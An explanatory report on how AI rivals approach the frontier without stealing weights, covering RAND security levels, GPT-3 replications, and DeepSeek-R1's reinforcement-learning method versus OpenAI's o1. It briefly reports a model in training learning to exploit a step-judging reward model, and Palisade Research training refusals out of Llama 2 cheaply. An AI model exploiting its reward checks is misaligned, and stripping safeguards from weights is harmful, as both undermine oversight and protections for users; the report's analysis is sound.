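# How rivals can reach the AI frontier without stealing model weights

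## What weight security protects and what it takes to build a frontier model

A trained artificial intelligence (AI) model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude consists of a very long list of numbers called model weights. Anyone with that list and enough computer chips can run the model, so developers use measures known as weight security to stop anyone copying the list out of their control. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, told American senators that people in the field broadly regard the weights of the best models as the first thing an AI company should protect (Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). But weight security does much less to prevent a rival from approaching the frontier, meaning the most capable models of the moment, by building a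 comparable model itself.

### What a thief gets

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes which token, a word or piece of a word, is likely to come next. The computation is mostly multiplication and addition, and the weights are the numbers that go into it. Before training, the weights are random and the output is gibberish. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, the developer runs trillions of words through the program in batches, adjusting the weights slightly after each batch to make the words that actually came next a little more probable. In post-training, the later stages, the developer adjusts the weights further until the model follows instructions, reasons through problems and uses tools. The program around the weights is short by comparison, and nearly everything the developer paid for ends up in the weights.

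Toner estimates that the weight file for one of today's leading models is probably several terabytes, small enough to fit on a single shop-bought hard drive. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, focuses on weights because they condense all the costly parts of making a model, namely computing power (compute), data and refinements of method. RAND cited an estimate that training GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023, would have taken a single graphics processor thousands of years, and a reported training cost of $78 million. The reported figure for Google's Gemini Ultra was nearly $200 million. Developers have since trained models with far more compute, so a current weight file condenses considerably more work.

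The thief's own costs are small. According to RAND, a thief needs the model's architecture and chips to run it on, besides the file itself. The architecture is the layout that determines which numbers multiply which, and the thief may be able to work it out from the structure of the weights. RAND estimated in 2024 that running the model would cost under half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words, but that price obscures the upfront expense of getting enough chips. To run at a useful speed, the chips must hold the whole file in memory. One data-centre chip holds a few hundred gigabytes at most, so a three-terabyte model needs ten or more. A company or a well-funded criminal group can find that many, though serving millions of customers takes vastly more.

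A developer that sells access to a model can watch for misuse, block requests and close accounts, but it has no such control over a stolen copy. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests does not help much either, because whoever has the weights can train the refusals away. Ladish (2024), in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, described how his group at Palisade Research, a non-profit, did this to Llama 2, whose weights Meta had released, for a few hundred dollars. A developer also cannot take back a leaked file. RAND counted one, or perhaps two, leaks of models that ranked among the best at the time, citing a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024.

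The weights file does not contain what is needed to build the next model. It includes no training data in usable form, no training code and no record of failed experiments. Someone who studies the weights can recover part of the design, but the team that produced it remains with the original developer and is already working on the next model.

### Running a model and building one

That gap between running a model and building one matters more than any other distinction for who can reach the frontier. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report on what it would take to keep development methods secret, compares what a thief gains from each kind of theft. Someone who copies a weights file can use the model's capabilities at once, without doing any research. An algorithmic insight, meaning a technique or piece of design know-how that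 makes AI systems better or cheaper, gives the thief nothing to run, but they can apply it to one generation of models after another.

Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. A rival that obtained the method before researchers published it would not have gained a new model immediately, but it could have made every language model it trained afterwards much more usable.

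A stolen model soon falls behind the frontier if the thief can only run it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. Over twelve months that is a factor of 2^(12/8), or nearly three. Meanwhile, developers increased the compute they used to train frontier models about fivefold a year. The two effects multiply, so "effective compute", the amount of training adjusted for better methods, grew about fifteenfold a year. If those rates held, someone who stole the best model and could only run it would be about fifteen times behind in effective compute after one year and more than two hundred times behind after two. Effective compute doesn't measure usefulness, however, and an old model can still do whatever it could do when it was new, including harm.

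Running a model and building one overlap in places, because a thief can train a stolen model further and use it for research. Both would help an organisation that already knows how to build models more than one that does not.

### The inputs to a frontier model

Toner divides a model's inputs into algorithms, data and hardware. Building a model also takes people who know how to combine them.

Weight security affects compute less than any other input. It stops a rival from using the results of compute that somebody else paid for, but it doesn't change how many chips the rival has. That depends on money and on American export controls on advanced chips. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai have the know-how but only a fraction of the compute, and they have found that know-how cannot make up for a severe shortage.

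Much of the training data was never under any one developer's control. RAND observes that developers often scrape it from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers. The more valuable data, which is harder to get, consists of examples that experts wrote for a particular purpose, ratings of one answer against another, and text that other AI models generated. Contractors hold some of this data, and securing a developer's weights does not protect it there. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training datasets to leading American developers, and Toner judged that much of it could probably be used to train advanced models.

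Algorithmic insights differ from weights mainly in size. Moving three terabytes of weights over a connection capped at 100 megabits a second takes almost three days, which gives a defender monitoring outgoing traffic time to notice. According to Toner, an insight often amounts to a few sentences, perhaps only one, so it can be sent in an email. In 2023 an intruder stole proprietary information about how OpenAI develops its technology from the company's internal communication channels, without taking any weights.

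Skilled people carry many of the same insights in their heads, and Toner notes that such secrets frequently move between companies and countries this way. These people can resign at any time, and they also have knowledge that can't be written down, such as a sense of which experiments are worth running and what a failing training run looks like.

So weight security protects the finished product and none of the four inputs directly. But a company that vets its staff, controls their devices and divides up its networks to protect the weights will also make its code and documents somewhat harder to steal. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat weight security as a necessary basis for protecting insights, which also requires further measures.

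### How well developers guard their weights now

Another reason RAND started with weights is that it is practical for developers to secure them. The file is large and can be kept on a few machines, and most people who work with a model need to send it requests but don't need to read the weights. The architecture is harder to protect because it takes much less data to describe and many more employees have to know it.

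After interviewing 32 experts and cataloguing 38 kinds of attack, RAND defined five security levels by the attackers each can probably stop. Security level 1 (SL1) stops amateurs, and SL2 stops most professionals who are looking for an easy target. SL3 stops cybercrime syndicates and insiders such as disgruntled employees. SL4 stops most routine operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies. SL5 would stop even one of the most capable states that had made the theft a top priority.

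The leading companies are now at around SL3. According to Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, the *Financial Times* reported on 4 December 2026 that two people familiar with the matter put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below that level. This is consistent with Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, which described a security programme that protects weights against most non-state attackers, including cybercriminals and corporate spies. The report left out of scope any state programme that specifically targets the company, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have or can request access to systems that process the weights. The last exclusion is a reason to think Anthropic may be just below SL3, because RAND's definition of that level includes insiders.

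According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic's next report, in August, kept states and sophisticated insiders out of scope and added that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, yet meets the higher bar. The company gave several reasons to expect protecting weights to get harder. One is that stealing them becomes relatively more attractive as developers close off other ways of extracting a model's abilities, for instance by checking customers more strictly. By the same logic, better-guarded weights should push rivals towards other methods.

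Companies and their critics agree that SL3 will not be enough for long. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, points out that Anthropic's current scaling policy, which sets out its safety commitments, names SL4 in its recommendations for the whole industry. Google DeepMind's framework recommends roughly SL4 once models can do AI research with little or no human involvement, though ailabwatch, a blog critical of the companies, sees no reason to find the plans credible. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly been hiring from American intelligence agencies to counter state espionage (Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). Still, progress up the scale looks slow. In February 2024 Ladish, who had earlier worked on security at Anthropic, guessed that most labs were between SL2 and SL3. Comparing his guess with the word of two unnamed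 people is rough, but it does not suggest a large improvement.

Even if every leading developer reached SL5 and nobody ever copied a weights file again, five routes to the frontier would remain open. A rival could pay for access to a leading model and train its own model on the outputs, which is called distillation. It could hire the people who built the leading model. Those people could also leave to found their own company. Anyone could still read the research that developers and universities publish. Unpublished insights could also leak through a careless conversation or a break-in. Whoever takes one of these routes still has to find the compute and do a great deal of work, so reaching the frontier may take a long time. How many organisations can get there if developers secure only the weights?

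## How rivals built models like GPT-3 from published research

In May 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3 and described how OpenAI had trained it. The model had 175 billion weights, ten times as many as any earlier model of the same type. OpenAI kept the weights private and sold access through an API, an interface that lets customers send requests to the model and receive its outputs. By September 2022, other organisations had nevertheless trained twelve models of the same class. Ben Cottier, who studied how they did it, knew of none that had involved theft.

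Cottier did this research at Rethink Priorities in 2022 and published it as *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*. He relied on papers, public records and exchanges with about 30 experts. He called a model GPT-3-like if it used all its weights for every token, had learned by predicting text, and had taken at least 10²³ arithmetic operations to train, about a third of GPT-3's total. He used training compute as a rough stand-in for ability, which he could not compare directly because developers reported different tests and some models worked mainly in Chinese or Korean. Of the nine models he studied closely, seven were GPT-3-like, including GPT-3 itself, and two were weaker models that interested him for other reasons.

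### Seven months to a better model, 23 to a copy

DeepMind, Google's London-based AI lab, was the first to overtake GPT-3. It finished training Gopher, a model with 280 billion weights, in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI's paper. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) reports that Gopher beat the best published results from language models, some of them GPT-3's, on about 81 per cent of the tasks compared.

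The seven-month figure understates how long catching up took. Geoffrey Irving, who had moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, told Cottier that DeepMind began scaling up its language models soon after he arrived, and that GPT-3 then gave the work an organisational push. OpenAI had also finished training GPT-3 some time before publishing the paper. Cottier guesses, with low confidence, that the delay was seven months, which would put the two finished models about 14 months apart.

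Meta was the first to successfully replicate GPT-3, in May 2022, 23 months after OpenAI's paper. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *OPT*, based most of the design of their largest model, OPT-175B, on GPT-3. Cottier defined a replication as a model trained from scratch with the same architecture that performs within two per cent of the original. OPT-175B narrowly met this definition, averaging about two per cent below GPT-3 on 14 tests.

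Well over a year of Meta's 23 months passed before the project began. Cottier estimated that the team had a trained model about 78 days after starting and took about four more months to publish.

Few developers wanted an exact copy of GPT-3. A company with the money to train such a model would usually rather have a better one, or one that worked in another language, and researchers get more credit for a new result. Cottier uses the term "incremental research" for making a fairly small change to a known method to get a comparable or better model. He counted nine GPT-3-like models built this way before Meta released its copy. AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up, used a larger vocabulary of tokens and finished its model about a year after OpenAI's paper. Baidu and Inspur built Chinese-language models, and Google built a larger model, PaLM, with 540 billion weights, in April 2022.

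The public could not download the weights of any of those nine models. Meta let anyone download its smaller models and offered OPT-175B to researchers on request, which Cottier calls open publication. He estimated that hundreds to thousands of researchers could now get a GPT-3-like model, far more than had ever built one. But nearly all of them gained only the ability to run and adapt such a model. The number of organisations able to build one had already grown through incremental research.

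### What OpenAI disclosed and what it left out

Brown and colleagues published a good deal about how they built GPT-3. For each of eight model sizes, they listed the number of layers, the width of each layer, the batch size and the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Such settings are called hyperparameters, and finding good ones by trial and error uses compute. They also gave the proportions of the training data. Filtered web pages made up 60 per cent, and the rest came from a second web collection, two sets of books and Wikipedia. Each of the eight models trained on 300 billion tokens.

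OpenAI withheld GPT-3's training code and dataset as well as its weights. It described the hardware only as Nvidia V100 chips in a Microsoft cluster, without saying how many. It also said little about how it had split the model, which was too large for any one chip, across many chips. Researchers at Nvidia later supplied much of the missing detail by publishing a thorough explanation of how to split large models, along with free software called Megatron-LM, which Meta, AI21 Labs and several others used.

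Cottier estimated that publishing every hyperparameter saves a replicator about 8 per cent of its compute, with a 90 per cent confidence range of 1 to 20 per cent. He also estimated that if OpenAI had released its code too, Meta would have finished about two weeks sooner, and EleutherAI, a volunteer collective with much less engineering experience, about two months sooner. These are guesses, but they suggest that what OpenAI left out delayed a capable rival by weeks rather than years.

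Some of what Meta needed was not in any paper. Zhang and colleagues trained on 992 of Nvidia's newer A100 chips, and over two months hardware failures forced them to restart the run by hand at least 35 times. They began with a peak learning rate twice the one OpenAI listed for GPT-3. Sometimes the model's error shot up, and they had to go back to a saved copy and continue with a lower rate. Meta then published its logbook of the whole run, so later teams could read about these problems before starting their own.

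The strongest rivals, though, benefited most from the evidence in OpenAI's paper that a much bigger model would be much better. Brown and colleagues showed that prediction error kept falling along a smooth curve as they added compute, up to a hundred times more than earlier measurements had covered. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and chips, and in Cottier's account they lacked only the conviction that models like GPT-3 were useful enough to be worth the expense.

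Publicity may have helped spur rivals to build models like GPT-3. OpenAI deliberately made the GPT-3 paper dull and skipped its usual blog post, and for six weeks public interest, measured by Google searches, stayed at one or two per cent of its later peak. Interest rose sharply in mid-July 2020, when people with early access to the API began posting examples of GPT-3 writing working software. Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work on large models by six months, with a range of one to 18 months. He could not tell how much of this was due to the paper, the excitement or inside knowledge. One former Google engineer told him that GPT-3 had impressed her as engineering but had not surprised her. If the excitement did matter, keeping the methods secret would have had a limited effect, because OpenAI could hardly sell GPT-3 without letting people see what it could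 do.

### What a replication cost

Cottier's estimates for the original and the copy, with 90 per cent confidence ranges in brackets, are as follows.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million (5–33) | $1.7 million (1.5–2.3) |
| All compute, including experiments and failed runs | $49 million (15–130) | $6 million (4–10) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
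| Time from start of project to trained model | 92 days | 78 days |

Most of the sevenfold fall in the cost of the final run came from better chips. An A100 can do this kind of work up to six times as efficiently as a V100, and in 2022 the two cost about the same to rent.

Skill can also replace money, up to a point. Cottier worked this out with a simple formula:

total compute cost = P × K × D ÷ U

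P is the cost of renting chips for the final run if they always worked at their theoretical top speed. For a copy of GPT-3 on A100s at 2022 prices, P is about $0.8 million. K is the compute for the whole project divided by the compute for the final run, so it rises with every failed attempt. D is the fraction of the list price that the developer pays, and U is the fraction of the top speed that the chips reach in practice.

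A leading lab might manage K = 2, D = 0.3 (because it owns its chips) and U = 0.5, and would spend about $1 million. A less experienced team renting its chips might have K = 5, D = 0.63 and U = 0.3, and would pay about $8.6 million. Cottier concluded that only the top three to seven labs could have copied GPT-3 with $2 million for compute, but that with about $10 million, four people with two years' combined experience training models with at least a billion weights could have done it. He admits that the formula is crude, since skill doesn't translate so neatly into efficiency.

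He judged compute to be the main obstacle, followed by expertise. For a typical GPT-3-like model, he estimated that compute cost 16 times as much as salaries, with a low estimate of three times. Collecting GPT-3's raw training data would have cost only about $660,000. As he acknowledges, salaries understate how hard it was to find people who had done this before, so the ratio alone does not show that compute was the bigger obstacle.

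EleutherAI's attempt to replicate GPT-3 is better evidence. A cloud company, CoreWeave, let the collective use its chips for free, but the collective never got enough of them. In February 2022 it released a model with 20 billion weights, trained with about a third of GPT-3's compute. Sid Black, who did much of the work, thought there was a 40 to 50 per cent chance that the group had the necessary talent and lacked only the chips. Cottier suspected that this was overconfident, because the group had never faced the problems of a full-sized training run. He was 85 per cent confident that in the first two years after GPT-3's publication, nobody had publicly built a similar model without the backing of an AI company worth more than $10 million.

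GPT-3's total compute bill was about a quarter of the reported cost of training Gemini Ultra three years later. Published methods have spread since then, but the compute needed to use them at the frontier has become much more expensive.

### What delay did

Publishing late was another way to slow rivals down. Cottier estimated that OpenAI could have had the GPT-3 paper ready four months earlier, and that DeepMind could have published on Gopher nine months earlier. Both seem to have waited partly to delay wide access to such a powerful model. Cottier thinks both delays slowed other developers significantly, though he did not estimate by how much. If GPT-3's success prompted others to start, OpenAI's four-month wait may have delayed them by nearly as long. Because DeepMind waited, for a year outsiders could not read that someone had overtaken GPT-3, or learn from the mistakes that Rae and colleagues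 described, such as using a memory-saving number format that somewhat reduced performance.

In a March 2022 paper, DeepMind researchers reported that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. The compute for a training run is roughly six times the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens. For GPT-3, that is 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.1 × 10²³ operations. Using DeepMind's formula, Cottier calculated that a model with 15 billion weights, trained on 1.17 trillion tokens, should predict text equally well with about 1.05 × 10²³ operations, a third as many. The paper came too late to help Meta with OPT-175B, but anyone who started afterwards could use less compute without having to repeat DeepMind's research.

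### Publishing since 2023

In 2022 Cottier was 70 per cent confident that the three leading developers of language models, which he took to be Google, DeepMind and OpenAI, would publish less in future. They soon did. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without disclosing its size, architecture, training compute, dataset or training method, citing competition and safety, so rivals learned far less about how to build it than they had learned about GPT-3 from that model's paper.

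Google DeepMind, formed in 2023 when Google merged DeepMind with one of its own AI teams, has also become more guarded about publishing. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) cites a *Financial Times* report in which seven current and former DeepMind scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy before publication. The company now waits six months before publishing papers it considers strategic, according to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*. One researcher could not imagine it releasing the transformer paper today. In that 2017 paper, Google researchers introduced the design that GPT-3 uses. Six months is shorter than the delay Cottier estimated for Gopher, but the rule applies to all papers the company considers strategic.

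The company also has motives other than protecting its methods. Researchers said it had held back work that made Google's own models look bad and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models (relayed in Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*).

Even the documents that companies publish for safety reasons have sometimes been late and short on detail. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document that gives key facts about how a developer built and tested a model. It published a simplified six-page card three weeks later, and British lawmakers accused it of breaking a promise to governments, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). Anthropic and OpenAI have also sought considerable control over what outside evaluators of their models may publish, out of concern for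 trade secrets, according to a Reuters report summarised by Stan (2026) in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*.

A count of scientific papers gives some support to this. John Ioannidis of Stanford University and his team looked at all 317 AI companies that had been "unicorns", private firms worth over $1 billion, between 1998 and 2025. More than half had never led a paper or preprint, according to *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*, an article in *China Science Daily* (许, 2026). OpenAI's work accounted for almost 40 per cent of all citations in the sample, yet only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had published five or more qualifying papers. The count leaves out blog posts and technical reports, where AI companies now put much of their research, and it excludes Google and Meta because it covers only private start-ups. It also does not show that publishing has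 declined, since many of these companies may never have published much.

Nur Ahmed, a researcher at the University of Arkansas, said in the same article that drug companies can publish because patents protect their discoveries, while AI companies gain little by disclosing theirs. Google patented parts of the transformer, but nobody has paid it for them.

Developers outside the leading American labs have kept publishing, as Cottier expected. EleutherAI and Meta had released their models partly in reaction to the secrecy of OpenAI and DeepMind, and he thought such a reaction would last at least five more years. Chinese companies have since become the most important source of this research. In December 2024 DeepSeek published a technical report on its V3 model that gave the architecture, the number of training tokens and the chip-hours used, and explained how its engineers had trained with low-precision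 numbers to save compute. Moonshot AI published similar details about Kimi K2 in July 2025, including a change to the training algorithm that kept a run of 15.5 trillion tokens stable. Both companies released the weights but not the training data. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, also released the data and code for Olmo 3 in November 2025, but those models were well below the frontier.

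A newcomer can still learn how to pretrain a large modern model from published work, which gives more practical detail than OpenAI did in 2020. It will find much less about the leading American labs' newest methods and has to work those out itself, as DeepSeek did when it built a reasoning model after OpenAI released its first.

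## How DeepSeek-R1 followed OpenAI's o1 without a published method

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, the first of what are now called reasoning models. Before answering, o1 writes a chain of thought, a long series of intermediate steps in which it can break a problem down, find mistakes and try other approaches. Its largest gain over OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o was in mathematics. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for very strong high-school students, GPT-4o solved 12 per cent of the problems on average and o1 solved 74 per cent. On 20 January 2025, a little over four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that did about as well as o1, and let anyone download the weights.

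### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), an announcement rather than a research paper, revealed that OpenAI had trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts problems and training makes the attempts that score well more likely. Two charts showed o1's accuracy on AIME rising smoothly as OpenAI used more compute for this training and as it let the model think for longer. OpenAI also printed a few chains of thought in full, so outsiders could see what good ones looked like.

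OpenAI's announcement of o1 did not give the algorithm, the training problems, the method for scoring answers or the size of the model. Users could not read o1's raw chains of thought, only a model-written summary. OpenAI said it needed to leave the chains unpolished so that it could monitor them for signs of manipulation, and it did not want to show unpolished chains to users. It also cited competitive advantage. A rival that collects enough chains of thought can train its own model to imitate them.

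### How DeepSeek trained R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) came out with the model and described DeepSeek's method, and the version *Nature* published that September added more detail. DeepSeek started from V3-Base, the pretrained model behind its V3. V3-Base has 671 billion weights, uses 37 billion of them for each token, and could already solve 15.6 per cent of the AIME problems.

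The team then gave V3-Base tens of thousands of problems whose answers a computer can check, mostly in mathematics, programming, science and logic. They left out mathematical proofs, which were too hard to check automatically. The instructions told the model to write its reasoning first and its answer afterwards, but did not tell it how to reason. Each training step went as follows:

1. The model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions.
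2. A program gave each answer a reward for being correct, by comparing it with the known solution or running the model's code on test cases. It gave a further reward for using the required format.
3. The program scored each answer against the other answers to the same question.
4. Training adjusted the weights to make answers with positive scores more likely and answers with negative scores less likely.

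Scoring answers against one another is the central idea of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that DeepSeek researchers had published earlier in 2024. The formula is:

score = (reward − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model writes four answers to a hard question, all in the right format, and only one is correct. The format reward is the same for all four and cancels out, which leaves rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.433. The correct answer scores (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong answer scores (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. If three of the four answers had been correct, each correct answer would have scored 0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. Training therefore shifts the model most strongly toward rare correct answers and away from rare wrong ones.

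If all four answers are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. So this kind of RL needs a base model that sometimes succeeds. DeepSeek first tried it on models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights, but their AIME results did not meaningfully improve. It got large gains only with models of 32 billion weights or more.

GRPO also needs fairly little compute. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, needs a second model, typically about as big as the one being trained, to predict how well each answer will turn out. GRPO uses the group's average score instead. To keep training stable, it limits how much a single step can change the model and penalises the model for drifting too far from a recent copy.

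After 10,400 training steps and about 5.3 million answers, DeepSeek had a model it called R1-Zero, which solved 77.9 per cent of the AIME problems. Its answers had become much longer. The model hardly used the word "wait" early in training, but the word became common after about step 8,000, often where the model stopped to re-examine its work.

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English, and the model was poor at tasks such as writing. To fix this, DeepSeek trained V3-Base on a few thousand of R1-Zero's correct solutions, which people and another DeepSeek model had rewritten in a more natural style. It then ran RL again, with an extra reward for staying in one language. Next, DeepSeek trained V3-Base again, this time on about 600,000 correct solutions from the resulting model and some 200,000 examples of writing, factual answers and other tasks. A final round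 of RL, which rewarded correct answers and, towards the end, helpful and harmless ones, produced R1.

### How R1 compared with o1

DeepSeek compared R1 with the version of o1 that OpenAI released on 17 December 2024. It took most of o1's scores from OpenAI's reports, saying that o1's API was difficult to access from mainland China.

| Test | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics contest) | 79.2% | 79.8% |
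| AIME 2025 (held after R1's release) | 80% | 75% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 96.4% | 97.3% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 2061 | 2029 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| Aider (editing code in several languages) | 61.7% | 53.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 47.0% | 30.1% |

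Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, found 11 scores in DeepSeek's main comparison that were reported for both R1 and o1, and o1 was ahead on six. Two of those six come from Codeforces, so if each test is counted once, each model led on five. Epoch AI still thought o1 was probably somewhat better overall, because developers tend to publish results that make their own models look good. The AIME 2025 scores also suggest that o1 was better, and neither company could have trained on those problems before R1 came out. R1 was furthest behind on factual recall, which depends heavily on what a model learned in pretraining.

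R1 probably took much less compute than o1. Pretraining V3-Base took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the same rule as for GPT-3 (6 × 37 billion active weights × 14.8 trillion tokens). Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ in total and o1 at 4 × 10²⁵, ten times as much. The o1 figure is speculative and assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that the later training added relatively little. If so, nearly all of the difference comes from pretraining, and the comparison does not show that DeepSeek had a more efficient way of teaching a model to reason.

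### What the quoted cost leaves out

The two widely circulated figures for the cost of R1, roughly $6 million and $294,000, are real, but they cover only the training runs that led directly to the finished models.

The larger figure comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. The report excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data from this total. The smaller figure covers the 147,000 chip-hours that Guo and colleagues counted for turning V3-Base into R1, at the same rent. It leaves out their trial runs on a smaller model, which used different chips, and the methods they tried and dropped. Neither figure includes salaries.

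These omissions are large. Epoch AI found that final training runs accounted for less than half of research compute at all three AI companies it examined. Cottier estimates that OpenAI spent about four times as much on compute for the whole GPT-3 project as on the final run. At the same ratio, DeepSeek's compute would have cost about $24 million, though nobody outside the company knows the true ratio.

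Comparisons with American spending often mix up the training stages as well. CTV News reported the $294,000 alongside a 2023 remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that training foundational models had cost "much more" than $100 million. Altman meant training large models from scratch, while the $294,000 covers only adding reasoning to a model DeepSeek already had.

For a rival with a strong base model, though, $294,000 is the more relevant figure. R1's additional training took about 5 per cent as many chip-hours as V3's. The method OpenAI had kept secret was cheap to use once someone had worked it out, but it required a model like V3, which was expensive to build.

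### How knowing that something works makes it cheaper to find

When nobody has reached a goal, a failed experiment may mean that the researchers made a mistake or that the goal is impossible. Suppose a lab has ten ideas for making a model reason, each costs $2 million to test, and exactly one works. Testing them in random order would take 5.5 tests and cost $11 million on average. But the lab doesn't know that any of them works, so it may give up after three failures or never begin. A rival's success removes that doubt, and if the rival also reveals enough to narrow the ten ideas to two, the average falls to 1.5 tests and $3 million.

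Epoch AI describes the help rivals get from knowing that something can be done as a "four minute mile" effect, after the idea that runners began to break four minutes for the mile once one of them had done it. o1 showed that long chains of thought were worth the compute, and OpenAI's announcement also indicated that RL was the way to get them.

DeepSeek still had to find out which kind of RL worked. It tried training a separate model to judge each step of the reasoning, but steps were hard to define and the model in training learned to exploit the judge's errors. It also tried a form of tree search, the technique behind DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo. Text has far more possible continuations than a board game, and the search tended to get stuck. Rewarding only the final answer was simpler and worked better.

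It is unclear how much DeepSeek owed to o1. DeepSeek already had GRPO, and Guo and colleagues describe an RL experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model Alibaba released in August 2024. Their wording suggests they ran it before OpenAI announced o1. If so, DeepSeek was already working on the method, and o1 mainly gave the company a reason to use it on a much larger model. GPT-3 had a similar effect on DeepMind, which already had the staff and chips.

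AlphaFold 2 is a clearer example, because academics with far fewer resources followed it. In late 2020 DeepMind used it to win CASP14, a contest in predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence. Outsiders learned that AlphaFold 2 took in sets of related protein sequences, used attention (the mechanism at the core of the transformer) to find connections between them, and had a component for building three-dimensional structures. They did not know the exact architecture, the error measure it trained on or the other training techniques. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team still came close to reproducing it within seven months. The team published its system, RoseTTAFold, on 15 July 2021, the same day DeepMind published its full method.

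RoseTTAFold came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 but did not match it. On a measure of how closely predicted shapes match real ones, it averaged about 80 per cent on the CASP14 proteins, against 90 per cent for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold used 1.4 × 10²¹ operations in training, about half as many as AlphaFold 2, so some of the shortfall may be due to compute. The rest may be due to details that DeepMind had not disclosed.

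The time between two releases is also a poor measure of how long copying takes. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so DeepSeek was probably more than four months behind. However, Epoch AI's writer had heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reimplemented reasoning models within about two weeks of the announcement. This is unconfirmed, but plausible for a company that already had a strong base model and plenty of chips. Even a company that knows the whole method must run the training, which may take months for a large new model, and the leader keeps improving in the meantime.

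### Whether R1 learned from OpenAI's outputs

DeepSeek may also have had more direct help. Soon after R1's release, news outlets reported that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training it on the outputs of OpenAI's models. In September 2026 three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory about six Chinese companies. They asserted that since at least late 2024 DeepSeek had run an organised campaign to collect training data from American models, and had used the data for R1 and V3. They also called the $5.6 million figure misleading because it left out the true cost of this data.

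The details do not fit the original R1 very well. The advisory lists 12 American models that DeepSeek supposedly used for R1 and V3, and o1 is not one of them. At least eight of the 12, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after the original R1, so DeepSeek could not have used them to make it. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of R1 and V3 that DeepSeek released later in 2025. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were available in time and could have supplied good answers to many requests, but not reasoning at o1's level.

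Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek's researchers told *Nature*'s referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues acknowledge an indirect influence. V3-Base was trained on web pages and e-books, and some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. They say they did not include such text deliberately, and they give July 2024 as the cutoff for V3-Base's knowledge, two months before o1 appeared.

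Both sides could be largely right. By DeepSeek's account, R1-Zero reached 77.9 per cent on AIME through rewards alone, without any worked solutions to imitate, and the finished R1 scored only two points higher. Copied chains of thought are therefore not needed to explain R1's mathematical ability. The same argument does not extend to everyday requests. On AlpacaEval, which tests how well models respond to them, R1-Zero scored 24.7 and R1 scored 87.6, and the training between them included the 200,000 general examples. Some of those came from the data DeepSeek had used to train V3, and its denial about reasoning examples does not cover them. The agencies say the capabilities DeepSeek extracted include legal work, question answering and several kinds of writing, but they do not list mathematics.

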